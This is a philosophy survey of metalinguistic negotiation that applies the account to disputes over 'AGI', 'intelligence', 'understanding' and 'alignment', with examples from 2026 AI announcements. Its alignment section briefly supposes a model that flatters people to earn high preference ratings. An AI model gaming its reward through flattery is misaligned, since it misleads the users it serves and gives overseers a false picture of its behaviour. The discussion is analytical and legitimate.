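Teresa Marques, in *What metalinguistic negotiations can't do* (2017), argues that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about value. It may not be sufficient, since the caterers negotiating over "chips" needn't disagree about the value of anything except a clear menu. It also seems unnecessary, since two people could agree on exactly which acts to call "cruel" and still argue about whether a cruel act is ever justified.

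Plunkett and Sundell can accept both points. They say that some evaluative disputes are canonical, and their reply to Hare requires only that others might not be. Marques's argument is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to use metalinguistic negotiation to explain what disagreement about value is. That person still has to explain what makes a dispute over a word a dispute about value, and the fact that it concerns a word can't explain that.

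Erich Rast, who is otherwise sympathetic to the metalinguistic approach, argues that it reverses the order of justification. Bob wants people to apply "morally right" to some lies that make people happier. If Chris asks why, Bob will say that happiness is what matters. His view about value justifies his view about how to use the phrase, not the other way round.

Here too, Plunkett and Sundell can distinguish the expressed disagreement from the one that motivates it. They can agree that Bob's views about happiness come first, and say only that he expresses his disagreement with Chris through a dispute over a phrase. But then Bob and Chris disagree about value in a way that the negotiation doesn't explain. If they state this disagreement with another evaluative word, such as "matters", we can ask whether they mean the same thing by that word. Plunkett and Sundell could call this a further negotiation,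 but at some point the speakers will reach words like "should", where the account may no longer apply. So Rast's objection doesn't undermine the reply to Hare, but it shows that the account can't be a complete theory of disagreement about value.

### How do speakers convey a view about a word?

It is puzzling that people can argue about how to use a word without mentioning the word. As Kocurek points out, nobody would expect to argue about biology without using any biological terms. Plunkett and Sundell leave open how speakers manage to argue about a word this way, but other philosophers have proposed several mechanisms.

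Poppy Mankowitz explains metalinguistic negotiation with the kind of reasoning that Grice described. Suppose someone goes through Secretariat's racing record and then says, "Secretariat is an athlete." The listener already knows the record, so the sentence seems to add nothing about the horse. Assuming that the speaker has a point, the listener infers that people should, in the speaker's view, use "athlete" in a way that covers horses. This explanation requires no new theory of literal meaning. But on Grice's view, speakers intend to convey what they imply, so the explanation is hard to apply to someone who sincerely denies having meant anything about a word.

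Rudolph (2023), in *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation*, treats the message as part of the content of what people assert. She starts from Robert Stalnaker's theory of conversation, in which speakers keep track of the assumptions they share, called the common ground. Theorists can represent the common ground as the set of possible worlds that those assumptions leave open. An accepted assertion removes from this set the worlds in which it is false.

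Rudolph's example is a dispute about whether Buffalo, New York, is in the Midwest. One speaker cites the official Midwest Census Region, which excludes New York. The other cites Buffalo's industrial history and dialect. They may agree on all these facts, and even know how the other prefers to use "Midwest". If they do, neither has any possible worlds left to rule out, and Stalnaker's theory can't explain what they disagree about.

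Rudolph therefore replaces worlds with pairs of a world and an interpretation of the language. In a simplified version of her example, the speakers have narrowed the possibilities to one world, *w*, but two interpretations of "Midwest" remain open: *c*, which follows the census, and *h*, which follows history and dialect. The common ground contains the pairs (*w*, *c*) and (*w*, *h*). "Buffalo is in the Midwest" is true only at (*w*, *h*), so a speaker who asserts it proposes to remove (*w*, *c*), and one who denies it proposes to remove (*w*, *h*). The speakers disagree because accepting both proposals would leave no pairs in the common ground.

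On this view, the argument from disagreement fails at step 3 instead of step 2. The contents of the two assertions do conflict, so in a sense the dispute is canonical. But the speakers still favor different interpretations of "Midwest", so conflicting contents are no longer good evidence of shared meaning.

Kocurek uses a similar framework but focuses on the speaker's state of mind. He says people have *semantic plans*, intentions to interpret words in certain ways. Suppose two people know how burritos are made and that New York's sales tax rules count them as sandwiches, but still disagree about whether burritos are sandwiches. One plans to interpret "sandwich" to include burritos, and the other plans to exclude them. A semantic plan can be incomplete, like a plan to eat out without having picked a restaurant. Someone may have decided that grilled cheese is a sandwich and soup isn't, but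 not yet have decided about burritos.

If the two people only reported their plans, they wouldn't contradict each other, since both reports could be true. They express the conflict by saying "Burritos are sandwiches" and "Burritos aren't sandwiches", because no interpretation makes both sentences true. They don't need to intend any further message about the word, so it's easier to see how people could have such a dispute without realizing it.

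Kocurek also separates the question of how *to* use a word from the question of how people *should* use it. Suppose Yahya admits that the astronomers' definition of "planet" is better for everyone but keeps the old one out of nostalgia. He and Nadia then agree about how people should use "planet", so they aren't engaged in a metalinguistic negotiation, but they still disagree about how to use it. Kocurek grants that some philosophers would deny that such cases are possible. If they are, they might help explain disputes over basic words such as "should", because two people could have conflicting plans for using the word without first agreeing on what it means. Plunkett and Sundell raised a similar idea in 2013 but didn't pursue it.

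Sometimes people can't agree on whether their dispute is about a word. In 2019 the *New York Times Magazine* published the 1619 Project, a collection that put slavery at the center of American history. In its opening essay, Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote that protecting slavery was one of the primary reasons the colonists declared independence. A group of historians demanded a correction, pointing out that many colonists opposed slavery. They insisted the errors they had found were "matters of verifiable fact", not of interpretation or framing. Hannah-Jones and the magazine's editor disagreed.

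Rudolph asks us to suppose that both sides agree about what the various colonists said about slavery. They could still disagree about how many colonists must have had a motive for it to count as a reason of "the colonists", and about what it takes to have such a motive. She concludes that most disputes like this involve metalinguistic negotiation, even though one side doesn't recognize it. She accepts that this attributes some error to speakers, but argues that those who call the dispute factual can still be right in important ways.

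Her analysis of this case assumes that the two sides agreed about the evidence. If they also disagreed about what the colonists thought, the same sentence could express both a factual disagreement and a disagreement about words, which her framework allows. Each side also had a practical reason to care about the label, because readers expect a magazine to correct a factual error but not to withdraw an interpretation it can defend.

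## Disputes over "AGI", "intelligence", "understanding" and "alignment"

People who argue about whether an AI system is intelligent, understands language or is aligned with human values may disagree about what the system can do. They may also agree about that and disagree about which words to use for it, as Yahya and Nadia do about Pluto. And sometimes a speaker benefits from leaving a word with two meanings, because an audience hears a large claim while the speaker can fall back on a smaller one. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, call this strategic polysemy. (Polysemy is a word's having several related meanings.)

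Several AI researchers and philosophers have concluded that these disputes are partly about words. They don't describe the disputes as metalinguistic negotiations, so applying Plunkett and Sundell's account here goes beyond these researchers' and philosophers' conclusions.

### "AGI"

"AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI as intelligent as humans. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AI researcher Toby Walsh was skeptical, saying in Information Age's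 *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at some trivial things that an eight-year-old can do.

Walsh didn't question Astra's test results, only how much they measured. The best-known result came from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI agent explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and must work out the goal and how to reach it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Both scores are correct, but someone who says that Astra has solved the test is counting the adapter as part of Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

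How much these scores matter depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC-AGI-3 scores provide little evidence of that, since hardly anyone is paid to solve such puzzles. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating computer programs, is more relevant, but using software is only part of most jobs.

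Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares several other definitions. Google DeepMind grades systems by their performance and the range of tasks they can do. It rated earlier language models "Emerging AGI", the first level, and reserved "Competent AGI" for systems closer to what most people had meant by the term. A near-perfect score on one kind of puzzle is evidence of high performance, but weaker evidence of range. Thirty-three authors proposed a psychometric definition instead, under which AGI must match the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. Using a standard psychological theory of human abilities, they found that the models they tested had wide knowledge but were very poor at storing long-term memories. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure long-term memory storage, and an adapter that carries reasoning over to the next request is not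 a long-term memory.

The scores bear most directly on a definition by the AI researcher François Chollet, whose work led to the ARC-AGI tests. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Aguilera Briones concludes that these definitions measure different quantities, so more evidence about a system won't necessarily lead their supporters to agree. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim that AI had become AGI by outperforming educated adults on many tasks held only under a definition based on task performance. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, before Astra existed, but the general point doesn't depend on either fact.

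If we apply Chalmers's test and bar "AGI", along with substitutes such as "human-level", people can still disagree about:

- whether Astra fails at simple tasks that children can do
- how much paid work it can do unsupervised, and how often it makes serious mistakes
- whether it can retain what it learns and build on it for months
- whether it can come up with ideas that its users couldn't. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, says that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster.

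Researchers can investigate all of these, so the dispute isn't merely verbal. But some people would probably still disagree once they had the answers. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quotes two of them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He treats how well the models did those things as a separate matter, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, replies that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet. Both men know how much text the models were trained on, but they disagree about whether "general intelligence" should require efficient learning, just as the sports radio callers disagreed about whether "athlete" should require being human.

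Brockman's position is harder to classify. AGI Society notes that neither he nor Huang specified a definition or a test, and someone who favors no particular usage isn't negotiating for one. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes this answer in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that "AGI" has become a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also called it that.

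This looks something like strategic polysemy. "Welcome to the AGI era" suggests a machine that can match a person, but the explanation commits OpenAI to much less. However, LaCroix and colleagues describe speakers who fall back on a narrow technical definition, and Brockman's was vaguer. He also admitted that the concept was fuzzy, so he wasn't really hiding the ambiguity.

People can also agree only in words. Brockman, Huang and Agüera y Arcas all think AGI is here. But Agüera y Arcas thinks it arrived years before Astra, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that Huang had already announced it once in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents. If they mean different things by "AGI", their agreement is no better evidence that they share a view than a dispute would be that they really disagree.

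The label "AGI" used to have contractual consequences. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI and set out a procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. Under terms that the companies announced in October 2025, an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, the companies said that the definition and the procedure hadn't changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), who quotes both statements, takes this to mean the end of the AGI clause. In September, Brockman said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, which supports Willison's reading.

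Before the change, the companies were in some ways like Don and Peggy with their tenure rules, since they couldn't drop a word in their contract. But the contract also had its own definition of "AGI". If the companies had disagreed about whether OpenAI had met that definition, they might have been arguing about what the contract meant rather than what "AGI" should mean.

The label still matters without the clause. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition can influence company valuations, regulation and public research. Nvidia has an interest in the definition too. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way. This gives Huang a reason to prefer a definition that Astra meets, though it doesn't make him wrong.

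### "Intelligence"

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says Alan Turing's 1950 paper inspired him. In his account, Turing found "intelligent" too poorly defined and replaced the question with a test of whether people could tell a machine from a human in conversation. (Turing's own question was whether machines can *think*.) Like Chalmers's approach, Turing's replaces a disputed word with a question that people can answer without agreeing on what the word means. The difficulty comes when someone wants to use the test result to decide whether the word applies.

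In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that by reasonable standards, current language models are generally intelligent. They started from a common informal definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They granted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but thought that humans clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly don't. They then argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike brain, a body or goals of one's own. In their view, we should judge machines on the same kind of evidence as people, namely what they say and what problems they can solve.

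Erika Johnson, reporting for their university, describes three tiers of evidence. The first includes ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. Chen and colleagues said that the best models had reached the first two tiers. The factual part of their case has since grown stronger. In September 2026, according to AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model had generated the proof and that the company had then used Astra to formalize and verify it, but outside experts had not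 yet examined it.

Replying to the commentary in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that intelligence can't consist in behavior alone, so better results wouldn't answer his objection. He imagines a machine that looks up its answers in an enormous table listing a good response to everything anyone could type. The machine would behave well, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin also denies that it is biased to demand more evidence from machines than from people. When we infer that a person is intelligent from what she says, we rely on knowing that she has a human brain and isn't reading the answers off a phone. Similarly, shoppers can usually recognize fruit at a glance, but would need to look harder if they knew that some of it might be fake.

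Some of Chen and colleagues' premises are plainly factual, such as those about exam results. But no experiment on a language model could establish their premise that intelligence doesn't require a body. They support it by pointing out that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. That is evidence about how people already use "intelligent", and perhaps a reason to keep using it that way. Daniel Story, another commenter, objects that they first define general intelligence by what humans can do and then dismiss human abilities such as motor control as anthropocentric requirements. On a charitable reading, they are proposing a better concept than the one they started with.

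The clearest proposal, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran singles out, is Chen and colleagues' assumption that humans have general intelligence. They set aside the view that nothing has it, because they consider that view "too disconnected from most AI discourse". That is a reason to use the term in a certain way, but it isn't evidence that humans have what the term refers to.

Maudlin may be making a proposal too. He says that we attribute intelligence to others when we think they are doing something appropriately similar to what we do. Scientists can find out how closely a model's processing resembles a brain's, but they can't learn from that which similarities are appropriate. He could answer that he starts from whatever humans use when they think well, whose nature we may not have discovered yet, and so isn't proposing a usage. If so, he is like the lawyer who thinks he can learn what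 torture is. Both sides may then mean the same thing by "intelligence", in which case one of them is wrong.

These disputes can arise without anyone exploiting an ambiguity. But LaCroix and colleagues do find an ambiguity being exploited in the name "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy coined in 1955 to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop.

### "Understanding"

Language models learn by predicting words in text, and critics have long argued that nothing could come to understand language that way. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, separates two abilities that people may have in mind. Inferential semantics concerns how expressions relate to each other, so that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns how words relate to things in the world. He finds five positions in the literature:

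1. Language models have only syntax, meaning patterns in which words follow which.
2. They have inferential semantics but not referential semantics.
3. They have both, because training gives them a *world model*, an internal structure that reflects how things are related.
4. They have both, because they belong to the right chains of communication. People can refer to James by picking up his name from others, without knowing much about him.
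5. Only chatbots have referential semantics, which they get from training on human feedback.

Søgaard suspects that the first two positions are largely the same. Whether a model's grasp of "car" and "vehicle" counts as syntax or semantics depends on how one defines syntax, and he thinks that supporters of the first position would accept the second if pressed. He does not go so far as to call the dispute merely verbal.

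Søgaard thinks that evidence about models' internal representations can help decide between the second position and the third. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. In models of different languages, the points form such similar patterns that researchers can line them up and extract a bilingual dictionary without giving the computer any translations. He argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only syntax or inferential semantics. This is a good example for someone who thinks that studying models' internals can settle whether they understand, because one side had reason not to expect the discovery.

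A defender of the second position could accept this result but reply that matching English to German doesn't connect either language to the world. Søgaard anticipates this reply by distinguishing weak referential semantics, which connects words to some representation of the world, from strong referential semantics, which connects them to the world itself. He claims evidence only for the weak kind. The two sides could agree about everything that happens inside the model and still disagree about whether the weak kind should be called "understanding".

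Whether a model belongs to the right chain of communication depends on its history, so internal evidence can't decide that either. Against the fifth position, Søgaard imagines a model that is already so good that training on human feedback changes nothing. The trained and untrained copies are then identical, but the fifth position implies that only the trained one can refer to things. He finds this absurd, though externalists may not, since they already accept Putnam's story about Twin Earth. Søgaard's own view combines the third and fourth positions. He thinks a world model is the natural way to fix what color words refer to, and that chains of communication do this better for names.

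Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, rejects the assumption that "Do these systems understand?" has a yes-or-no answer. Following Wittgenstein, he treats understanding as an ability that comes in degrees and that we judge relative to a comparison class. Someone can understand calculus well for a high school student but badly for a mathematician. So two people who disagree about whether a chatbot understands calculus may be using different thresholds for the same word, as Oscar and Callie do with their chili.

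Stokhof also distinguishes changing a concept from changing our knowledge of what it applies to. The discovery that models of different languages have similar patterns changes our knowledge. A decision to count weak reference as understanding would change the concept, or at least make it more precise. But he doubts that philosophers can change concepts by designing better ones, because it is unclear who has the authority to do so and how they would persuade anyone else. He expects the concept to shift as people get used to living with AI. He points out that cheetahs outrun every human sprinter, but we don't race them or regard them as competitors. If he is right, what people come to call understanding may depend more on how they use these systems than on the outcome of the debate.

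Some researchers argue openly about which words to use. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, proposes replacing "reasoning" with "inference", which has fewer psychological connotations. Part of his argument is factual, namely that training a model to predict words doesn't force it to be logical, and that it may respond differently to two logically equivalent prompts. Researchers can measure how often this happens, and someone can accept their results and still prefer the word "reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues discuss an influential paper on "chain of thought", the practice of having models write out intermediate steps. The paper left open whether the models were actually reasoning, but its title included the phrase "elicits reasoning".

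### "Alignment"

In technical work, aligning a model often means training it to do well on a measurable stand-in for what people want. For example, developers may train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then reward the first for answers the second rates highly. In public debate, as LaCroix and colleagues point out, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between AI and human values. A model could earn high ratings by flattering people, and so be aligned in the technical sense but not the moral sense.

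Without the word "alignment", we can still ask whether the model scores well on the stand-in, whether it does what its users intend, and whether it acts well, including when its users want it to do harm. When Astra came out, the OpenAI research executive Amelia Glaese told reporters that the company had taught it to "stay in bounds of what the user intended". She was answering the second question, and we can check whether she was right without deciding what "alignment" means.

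People could still negotiate over the word. Suppose a model refuses to help its user commit fraud. One researcher says the model is well aligned, and another says it isn't, because it disobeyed. They agree about what the model did, but if their laboratory has promised to release only aligned models, they have a reason to argue about what should count as aligned.

LaCroix and colleagues make a different claim, that the ambiguity benefits the people who use the word. Developers can seem to offer ethical assurance while committing only to a technical result. LaCroix and colleagues call this *glosslighting*, a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". It doesn't require an intention to deceive, since a developer may sincerely mean the technical sense and still benefit when investors and policymakers hear the moral one.

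They support this claim with examples of how people use such words and with an account of what companies, researchers and journalists stand to gain. This makes the benefit plausible, but the claim is about effects rather than intentions, so it needs evidence of effects. One could test whether policymakers trust a model more after reading that it is "aligned" than after reading that it "scores well on human preference ratings". The ambiguity may also backfire. If a company calls its model aligned and the model then does something terrible, few people will be satisfied to hear that the company only meant that the model scored well on preference ratings.

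Glosslighting differs from metalinguistic negotiation because it works only while the word's meaning stays unsettled. The two researchers at the laboratory each want "aligned" to have one meaning there, and at most one of them can succeed. A glosslighting developer needs no opponent and would lose the advantage if everyone settled on either meaning. Introducing separate terms is therefore a good remedy for glosslighting, because a developer who has to say "trained on preference ratings" can no longer count on anyone to hear "good". For people who are negotiating, separate terms can mean giving up what they were arguing for, as they would for Secretariat's admirers.
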